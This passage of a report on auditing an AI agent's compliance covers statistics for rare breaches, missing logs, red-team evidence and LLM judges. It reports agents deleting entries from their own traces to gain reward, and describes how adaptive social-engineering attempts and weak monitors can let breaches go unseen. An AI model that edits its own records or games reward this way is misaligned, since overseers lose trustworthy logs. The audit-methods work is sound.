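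Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target. The method depended on a separate record of the system's final state. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

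The estimate can also fail without warning, especially if some kinds of action are more likely than others to go missing. In one simulation, losses were a fifth higher among actions that left no mark on the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was hardly any wider than before. This is a serious weakness in a compliance audit, where actions may be missing because they were breaches. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. Even a correct estimate of 8 missing actions would not show how many broke the rule.

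### Outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes the deciding fact does not exist yet when the auditor looks. A bank may approve a card payment today and learn only weeks later that it was fraudulent. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes how evidence deteriorates during the wait, using four dimensions:

- *Completeness* is the share of decisions whose outcome is known. It falls as new decisions pile up without outcomes.
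- *Freshness* is how recent the known outcomes are. It falls every day that no new ones arrive.
- *Reliability* is whether the evidence still describes the system's performance correctly. It falls if fraudsters change their methods, and nobody can confirm this until the outcomes arrive.
- *Representativeness* is whether the evidence covers the cases the system now handles. It falls if, say, a new group of customers starts using the service.

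Delay alone reduces completeness and freshness. The other two suffer if something changes during the wait. Solozobov combines all four into a score between 0 and 1:

score = gate × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

The gate equals 1 when completeness and reliability are both above a set minimum, and shrinks when either falls below it. A high freshness score therefore cannot make up for most outcomes being unknown.

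Solozobov applied the score to a public set of 590,540 online transactions. In a simulation where only time passed, the score fell below the chosen minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. By day 60 it was 0.42, or 0.24 if the pattern of fraud also changed. The exact dates mean little, because Solozobov chose the weights and how fast freshness declines, and deliberately used a simple fraud model whose poor accuracy kept the score low.

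While companies wait for real outcomes, they rely on substitutes such as watching for unusual transactions or shifts in a model's scores. These checks detected a change in all five 30-day periods when Solozobov altered the transactions, but in none when only the fraud labels changed. Everything the checks measured had stayed the same, so only real outcomes could have revealed the problem.

The wording of the insurer's rule largely avoids this difficulty, because whether a caller passed an identity check is known at once. If the rule instead forbade disclosure to *impostors*, the auditor would have to wait for customers to discover and report the fraud, and some never would. But if the phone system delivers its logs only at the end of each month, a mid-month audit will find no record of checks that did take place.

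### The insurer's record

For the insurer's requirement, each conversation's record should contain the following fields.

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Conversation number, date and agent version | To confirm that the conversation is in scope |
| Every message delivered to the caller, with its time | To see whether and when the agent disclosed data |
| The account that the data came from | To compare it with the account that the caller was cleared for |
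| Every identity check, with its result, time, method and account | To see whether the caller passed before the disclosure |
| An identifier shared by the chat and phone systems | To link a check by phone to the right chat |

The auditor can add some of the labels later by reading the messages, although people and programs both make labelling mistakes. The auditor cannot determine the time of a phone check from the text. The record does not need the caller's answers to the security questions, and leaving them out limits the harm if the record leaks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that keeping everything creates privacy risks.

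If the identity-check field is blank, the auditor should first look at whether the agent disclosed any account data. If it did not, there was no breach. If it did, the auditor should look for an earlier identity check in the chat and then in the phone system's log. If either source shows one, there was no breach. If neither does and the phone log is complete, the disclosure was a breach. If the phone log is incomplete, the verdict is undetermined.

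A few undetermined conversations can prevent an overall verdict. Suppose the auditor finds no confirmed breach among the 3,000 conversations but cannot resolve 12 of them. The breach rate in the sample could be anything from zero to 12 in 3,000, which is four times the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, so the auditor cannot report either that the agent complies or that it does not. Even 3 undetermined conversations could bring the sample rate up to the tolerance, before any allowance for chance.

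The blanks are probably related to breaches, because one reason for a blank identity-check field is that nobody checked the caller's identity. Dropping the 12 conversations and calculating the rate from the other 2,988 would therefore probably bias the result, and counting the blanks as passes would be worse. Under a "never" rule the blanks would matter less, since one confirmed breach elsewhere in the sample would be enough to show non-compliance.

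The insurer can look for such gaps before an audit begins. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* recommends regularly picking one real case and reconstructing it from the records within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The resulting file should show what happened and when, which version of the system was running, which information shaped the outcome, and who was responsible for reviewing it. If the company cannot produce the file, its controls have a weakness, but this does not prove wrongdoing.

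Before calculating a breach rate, the auditor should:

1. List the facts that would make a conversation a breach, and find the field that contains each one.
2. Find out which system writes each field, and whether the agent or its operator could change it.
3. Confirm that "no check took place" and "nothing recorded" appear as different values.
4. Compare the number of stored conversations with a count from a system that the chat platform does not control.
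5. Ask which conversations the insurer has deleted, and under what rule.
6. Confirm that late entries, such as the month's phone logs, have arrived.
7. Mark a conversation as undetermined if a deciding fact is missing, and name the record that would settle it.

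## How many observations are enough

Suppose the auditor has read all 3,000 of the insurer's conversations and found no breaches. Suppose also that every record is complete and the labels are correct, since labelling mistakes need a separate correction. To decide whether this is enough to show that the agent breaches the rule in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, the auditor needs a short calculation and some assumptions that often fail.

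### The bound after a clean sample

If the agent's true breach rate is p, a randomly drawn conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 conversations with no violations, the upper bound on the agent's violation rate is 0.0998%, just inside the tolerance of 0.1%. An agent with a rate above that bound would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The smallest clean sample that would pass is 2,995 conversations.

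The *rule of three* simplifies the formula by approximating the upper bound as 3/n after n clean observations. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. A tolerance of 1 in N therefore takes about 3N clean observations, so a tolerance of one in a million would take about three million.

If one of the 3,000 conversations contained a breach, the upper bound would rise to 0.158% and the auditor could no longer report compliance. Even an agent with a true breach rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the rule allows, would fail this zero-breach test about a quarter of the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by planning a larger sample and allowing a breach or two.

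| Breaches allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

An agent whose violation rate is half the tolerance would usually fail under any of these plans. If the insurer expects its agent to be only slightly better than the rule requires, it needs a much larger sample, or it will probably get no verdict.

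### Conversations that come in groups

The formula assumes that each conversation is a separate random draw. Suppose the auditor had instead saved time by drawing 300 callers and reading ten conversations from each. Conversations with the same caller tend to be similar. If a caller's unusual type of account causes the agent to make a mistake once, it will probably do so again, so the tenth conversation adds less information than the first.

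Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if conversations in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. To correct for it, they usually divide the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group size. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 3,000 conversations then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.19%, nearly twice the tolerance.

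Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, and that putting the reduced sample size into a formula for zero events is a rule of thumb. A beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own breach rate, gives a bound of about 0.14% for the same groups and correlation, and the insurer fails under either method. A sample with no breaches cannot be used to estimate the correlation, so the auditor has to take it from earlier audits or assume a cautious value.

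Drawing conversations singly and at random avoids the problem for a verdict about March, even if the agent's breaches cluster. People who test models with written prompts often can't do this, because they produce the prompts from a few templates. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Four of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts drew such a response. Readers can work out that the rate per prompt was probably between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they can't recover the rate per response, which matters more to users.

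### What a clean red-team result is worth

Kaur's main subject is *red-team* evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful output. Developers often cite a clean result as evidence of safety. Kaur calculates the probability that a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result anyway, and calls this the probability of *false certification*. The formula is again (1 − p)^n. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 59.4% on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

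| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come out clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and none is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. Because safety benchmarks can rule out common failures, Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless. The false-certification probability, like a confidence level, is not the probability that a particular model is unsafe.

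The *likelihood ratio* is a more direct measure of what a result is worth. It is the probability of the observations if the system is unacceptable, divided by their probability if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. For a clean sample, the ratio is

((1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

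Kaur mostly compares an unacceptable rate with a rate half as high. If those rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. The insurer's 3,000 clean conversations have a ratio of 0.22, so an acceptable agent is about 4.5 times as likely to produce them. If "acceptable" means 1 in 10,000, the factor is 15. The factor can't go much above 20 on any definition, because a perfect agent is only about 20 times as likely as one at the limit to produce a clean sample. A sample that just passes a 95% test is therefore weaker evidence than readers may infer from the 95% figure.

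A single breach can count in the agent's favour. At the rates Kaur uses, one breach in 3,000 conversations has a ratio of 0.45, because an agent that breaches once in 1,000 conversations would average three breaches. One harmful output in a run of 520 prompts has a ratio of 1.54 and counts against the model.

### How strong the evidence has to be

How low the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost and on how likely the system was to be unacceptable before the test. Kaur derives the threshold from a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty:

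1. Accept the system if the expected cost of accepting it is no higher than the expected cost of holding it back. In symbols, P(unacceptable) × cost of wrongly accepting ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of wrongly holding back.
2. Let L be the cost of wrongly accepting divided by the cost of wrongly holding back. The condition then becomes: the odds that the system is unacceptable are at most 1/L.
3. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result.
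4. So accept the system if the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / (L × prior odds).

Suppose a regulator considers it 100 times worse to accept an unacceptable agent than to delay an acceptable one, and starts from even odds. The threshold is 1 / (100 × 1) = 0.01. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the auditor needs 9,204 clean conversations to reach it. The insurer's 3,000 pass the 95% test but fall far short of this number. If earlier evidence had already lowered the odds to 1 to 20, the threshold would be 0.2, and 3,217 clean conversations would be enough.

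The costs and the prior odds are judgements, so the regulator should fix them beforehand, like the tolerance. If L times the prior odds is 1 or less, the regulator following the rule accepts the system without any test, which is a good reason to ask where a confident prior came from. Missing the threshold does not show that the agent is non-compliant, so the regulator needs a separate rule for choosing among the remaining verdicts.

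The same formula shows when testing becomes hopeless. If a tester can afford at most N independent trials, a clean result can reach the threshold only if the unacceptable rate is above roughly

−ln(threshold) / (N × (1 − r))

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, even a threshold of 0.5, which merely halves the odds, is out of reach for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For a threshold of 0.01, the limit is about 9 in 100,000. Below that, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

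The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and cheaper testing would raise it. A tester can also count a more frequent event. The insurer could count every conversation in which the agent *retrieved* account data before an identity check, whether or not it disclosed the data. That rate would be easier to bound, and an upper bound on it would also apply to the rate of disclosures if the agent can't disclose data it hasn't retrieved.

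### An adaptive campaign counts as one trial

A skilled tester adapts each prompt to the agent's earlier responses. Someone trying to trick the insurer's agent might claim to be a customer's widow, see how the agent responds, and adjust the story. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts without a disclosure count as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A second trial would mean starting again with a different tester, or a different random seed if the tester is a program, and carrying nothing over from the first.

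One campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would break an unacceptable agent 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails to break the agent, the likelihood ratio of unacceptable to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if an unacceptable agent fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign would break an acceptable agent 85% of the time, failing to break the agent gives a ratio of only 0.67. Even five such results are weaker evidence than one from the better campaign.

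These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To learn how often a campaign breaks unacceptable agents, a tester has to try it on an agent with a known weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the results. The rate for acceptable agents is even harder to measure, because someone first has to know that an agent is acceptable. Without both rates, nobody can calculate how strongly a red team's failure to break an agent supports the conclusion that it is acceptable.

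### Looking more than once

The auditor must choose one row of the sampling plan before reading any conversations. Suppose the auditor plans for zero breaches, finds one in the first 2,995 conversations, and switches to the next row by reading 1,747 more. Each row on its own gives an agent at the limit a 5% chance of passing, but that chance rises to about 7.6% if the auditor is willing to switch once, and to about 9.4% if the auditor is willing to switch again, to the third row.

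Each extra check of the data raises the risk of a wrong verdict. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Companies do much the same when they watch a dashboard and stop once the figures look good. Solozobov acknowledges the problem for repeated checks of whether evidence is sufficient, but the experiments on card payments used plain thresholds that do not correct for it.

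One remedy treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the agent's breach rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. If the auditor tunes the bets to an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, each clean conversation multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each breach divides it by ten. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the total after every conversation, stop as soon as it reaches £20, and report with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000.

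Without a breach, this takes 3,327 conversations, and a breach adds about 2,560 more. The ordinary zero-breach test is the extreme case in which the auditor bets everything on a perfect agent. The auditor then reaches £20 after 2,995 clean conversations, but loses all the money after a single breach.

Making such bets against every possible rate produces a *confidence sequence*. At any moment, it consists of the rates against which the money has not yet reached £20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size or stopping time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence contains the true value at all moments simultaneously, with the stated probability, so the auditor may stop for any reason. Its intervals are wider, but in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard,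 Ramdas and colleagues, 2018), a well-chosen sequence stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

A poorly chosen sequence can require far more observations. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple formula that works for any yes-or-no outcome. After 3,000 clean conversations, its margin at 95% confidence is still 3.2 percentage points, 32 times the insurer's tolerance. The insurer would need about 3.4 million clean conversations to pass. The margin is this wide because the formula allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, whereas the number of breaches varies much less when breaches are rare.

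Betting also lets an auditor choose each case based on earlier results. Many people already test AI systems this way, often with only 10 to 50 cases. Zhou and colleagues show that such an audit can sometimes reach a rigorous conclusion after as few as 20 observations. The audit tests whether some sizeable group of cases falls below a performance threshold. It cannot estimate the average rate, because the auditor has deliberately looked for difficult cases. Passing the audit shows that no such weak group exists only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one if it did. The insurer still needs a random sample to test its limit of 1 in 1,000.

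### Certifying against a published limit

All these calculations need a numerical limit on the failure rate, which AI laws rarely give. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage certification procedure modelled on aviation. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must handle. In the second, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure rate within that range, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. The developer has no say in the limit, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test.

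The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the system. For an image classifier, RoMA works as follows:

1. Take one image and make many random small changes to it, all within the permitted range.
2. For each altered image, record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, try to transform them so that they do.
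4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The bell curve lets the method estimate the probability of failures that did not occur in the test. The method therefore needs fewer observations, but its answer depends on the far end of a curve fitted mostly to data near the middle. For language models whose input contained random typing errors, the scores often failed a normality test even after transformation. Levy and Perl accept that the method then offers no formal guarantee. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the normality assumption holds, or checking every possible variation, which is feasible only for small problems.

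They also report that the estimates stayed accurate when the assumption failed. In one comparison, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, exceeds the insurer's whole tolerance.

Levy and Perl's main example, a worked illustration rather than a test of a real product, is an automatic braking system with a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, borrowed from aviation. The margin of error makes this limit look unattainable. gRoMA calculates the margin with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Levy and Perl call notoriously conservative. Shrinking the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 sampled images. The zero-breach formula would need about 4.6 billion clean trials for the same limit.

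### Failures too rare to find by testing

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

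Their argument assumes an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has watched the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the rate is constant, the observer's probability that the software will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So the observer must see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even a 50% chance to a billion more. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but there are seldom enough copies before release.

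Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Even if ten earlier products developed by the same method all met the requirement, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of failing to meet it. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the improvement modest.

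If the insurer adds a second agent to check the first, the auditor should test the pair as a single system, because the two may fail in the same conversations. If each let through 1 breach in 1,000 conversations and their failures were independent, both would fail in only 1 conversation in a million, and the insurer could support that figure with two samples of about 3,000. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this for language-model agents in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed over to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which either did. At that rate, the insurer's two agents would both fail in about 1 conversation in 1,060, hardly better than one agent alone. Using a different model for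 the second agent reduced the overlap in failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

Some later writers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available, and cheap computing had already made much longer simulated tests possible. In such tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

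The most developed reply to their argument brings in other evidence through the *prior*, the assessor's beliefs before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers", rather than a probability for every possible failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a test without failures, that prior puts the other 10% of belief on a rate just above the required limit, because that is the unacceptable rate such a test is least able to rule out.

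The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars meet the stricter goal, 69 million are enough. If that prior confidence is only 10%, the figure is 476 million. In the calculations that use a prior, the 95% is the assessor's probability that the fatality rate is acceptable, which an ordinary confidence level is not.

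The insurer could use the same method. Suppose a separate, simple program blocks all account data until the identity system reports a successful check. Engineers can inspect and test such a program far more thoroughly than they can a language model. If their work justified 90% confidence that the breach rate is at most 1 in 100,000, then 755 clean conversations would be enough to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. With 10% confidence, the auditor would need 5,191. Evidence about the design can therefore replace thousands of observations, but only if the 90% confidence is well founded, and the clean conversations provide little evidence of that.

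The method has limits. In the car example, no amount of clean driving could support a claim stricter than the goal in the prior, because the assessor had expressed no belief about lower rates. Results also depend heavily on how much of the prior the assessor specifies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also be clean. An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602. One who specifies only part of that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. For some partial priors, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

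Independence between tests matters here too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied assessors who suspect that one test's outcome affects the next. If such an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long enough run without failures eventually lowers that confidence. The assessor begins to see the run as evidence that the tests are repeating one another, in which case the thousandth success adds almost nothing to the first. The insurer's tests could easily repeat one another if it tested its agent by replaying slight variations of one script.

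## Correcting for errors in how breaches are detected

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every label is correct. Reading 3,000 conversations by hand is slow, so the auditor will probably use a *detector* for much of the work. This is a person, program or language model that labels each conversation as a breach or as harmless. *Sensitivity* is the share of real breaches that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it doesn't flag. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity misses one breach in five and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200. Measuring both rates requires running the detector on a *calibration set* of conversations that people have already labelled.

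### From the flagged rate to the breach rate

The conversations that a detector flags include both real breaches and false alarms. If the auditor knows the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), they can calculate the true breach rate, p, from the flagged rate, f.

1. A share p of conversations contain a breach, and the detector flags Se of them. They contribute Se × p to the flagged rate.
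2. The other 1 − p are harmless, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them. They contribute (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).
3. So f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).
4. Solving for p gives p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags that a breach-free system would produce anyway, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for misses.

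*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For a detector with the sensitivity and specificity above, the error changes direction at a true breach rate of about 2.4%. The insurer's tolerance is 0.1%, so the raw flagged rate would make its agent look much worse than it is.

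The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model labelled 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs as containing some evidence of substance misuse. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

If a detector raises few false alarms but misses many breaches, the raw figure is a lower bound on the true rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a rate of 10.91%, to be read as "at least" that much. Its false-alarm rate was no more than 1.5%, which hardly matters next to 10.91%, but 1.5% would be fifteen times the insurer's tolerance.

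### A detector that misses breaches

Suppose the insurer's detector has a sensitivity of 0.8, never raises a false alarm, and flags nothing in 3,000 conversations. The upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.0998%, the same as for a clean sample with perfect labels. But the flagged rate is only 0.8 times the breach rate, so the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.0998% / 0.8, or about 0.125%, and the agent no longer passes. To pass the agent, the auditor would need 3,744 conversations without a flag, compared with 2,995 if the labels were perfect.

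The sensitivity of 0.8 is itself an estimate. If it came from a test in which the detector flagged 80 of 100 known breaches, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 0.72, and the bound would rise to about 0.14%. Because either estimate could be wrong, the auditor would also have to use a confidence level above 95% for each to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

### A detector that raises false alarms

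False alarms do more damage. Suppose the sensitivity is still 0.8, the specificity is 99.5%, and the detector flags 18 of the 3,000 conversations, or 0.6%. The corrected breach rate is

(0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.795 ≈ 0.13%

A rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.47%, so the verdict is undetermined. The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.4%, the estimate would be exactly zero, and if it were 99.6%, the estimate would be 0.25%, two and a half times the tolerance. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a condition is, likewise treats specificity as the limiting factor when the condition is rare.

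The rough interval assumes that the auditor knows both error rates exactly. Lee and colleagues give a formula that also allows for uncertainty in the calibration set. If the auditor had estimated the specificity from 1,000 harmless conversations, the upper end of the interval would rise from 0.47% to about 0.78%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the tolerance into a flagged rate and lower it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the detector. In 3,000 conversations, an agent exactly at the insurer's limit would produce 17.4 flags on average, and a perfect agent would produce 15, all false alarms. To be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit, the auditor could accept no more than 10 flags. A perfect agent would pass only about 12% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about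 54,000 conversations, even if the auditor knew the error rates exactly. The paper's main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, where the same false alarms would hardly matter.

### Reading the flags and sampling the rest

At a true breach rate of 1 in 1,000, about six in seven of this detector's flags are false. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 contain a breach, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

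*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, gives a rule that applies to any detector, including a human one. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate must be at least as large as the odds against the event. The odds against a breach are 999 to 1, and this detector's ratio is 160. To meet the rule at the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.92%.

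People therefore have to read the flagged conversations before anyone calls them breaches. The insurer has only 18 to read, and reading them helps far more than a statistical correction. If the reviewers find all 18 harmless, missed breaches are the only detection errors left to correct for, and the upper bound falls from 0.47% back to 0.125%. The result depends on the reviewers' judgement, but 18 conversations are few enough for two people to read carefully.

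Finding the misses is harder, because they are among the 2,982 unflagged conversations. If the auditor reads 300 of these at random, each represents 9.94 conversations, so finding one breach suggests about ten in total. If the auditor finds none, there could still be as many as 28 breaches in the rest, at 95% confidence. A sample of this size can expose a detector that has failed badly but cannot show that the agent is within its limit. The auditor can do better by reading only conversations in which the agent retrieved account data, since the others cannot contain a breach if the retrieval log is complete.

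The alternative is to measure the sensitivity on known breaches, which are scarce. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that a usable estimate takes about 100 verified positive cases. If one transcript in ten is positive, someone has to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. If breaches occur at the insurer's limit, someone has to screen about 100,000. The insurer could plant breaches by staging conversations in which the agent leaks data, but planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones. Mohl and colleagues used planted flaws while developing their detectors and left them out when measuring performance.

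One way to correct for a detector's errors is to have people label a random set of conversations, use them to measure the detector's error rates, and let the detector label the rest. Lee and colleagues worked out when this gives a better estimate than counting the breaches in the human-labelled set directly. By their formula, the insurer's corrected estimate would have about eight times the variance of the direct count, however many conversations the detector labelled, so human reviewers' time is better spent checking the conversations it flags.

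### How good language models are as judges

Many detectors are now language models that read a transcript and decide whether it breaks a rule (*LLM-as-a-judge*). Their accuracy varies widely. Mohl and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search test transcripts for four kinds of flaw. Sensitivity ranged from 0.17 to 0.93 and specificity from 0.84 to 0.97. Even at a specificity of 0.97, the insurer would get about 90 false alarms in 3,000 conversations. The human graders saw the models' output before giving their own labels, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

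Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but a high agreement rate can hide missed violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models agreed with human labels on 24 of 30 agent runs (80%) from one benchmark. People had found five violations in those runs, and the committee found only one of them. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels on 25 runs. The committee's *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

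*PROBE* (2026) reports a similar failure. Two of its authors labelled 208 instances in which an agent might have broken one of four policies, and they disagreed about only one. The judge's agreement with them was close to chance. One policy, which the paper rates as critical, forbids changing a record before the user has explicitly confirmed the change. None of the judge's flags for this policy were right, and the researchers later replaced the judge with a fixed program that checks for an earlier confirmation. The insurer's rule has the same structure, so a program can do most of the checking if the insurer's records include the identity checks. The program may still need a language model to recognise account data in free text.

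Judges do well on some tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge labelled whether chatbot responses showed particular undesirable behaviours. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as they agreed with one another. Each label concerned one response and one named behaviour, so the judge did not have to follow a long conversation.

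### A judge that noticed defects and did not report them

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People read the full transcripts of test conversations and listed the defects. In one batch they found nine recurring defect patterns, and the check had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing. Across all batches, the check caught about 18% of the patterns.

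The language model detected more faults than these figures suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms an order. But the scoring form had only three headings (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 conversations got their low mark under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use those marks. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke one of a few fixed rules.

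An auditor who learns that the judge flagged nothing should ask what it could have flagged and where its flags go. The judge did worst on defects that show up only across several turns. In one scripted test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through and then confirms an order that already contains dairy. A disclosure without an earlier identity check is the same type of fault, because the disclosing message looks normal on its own.

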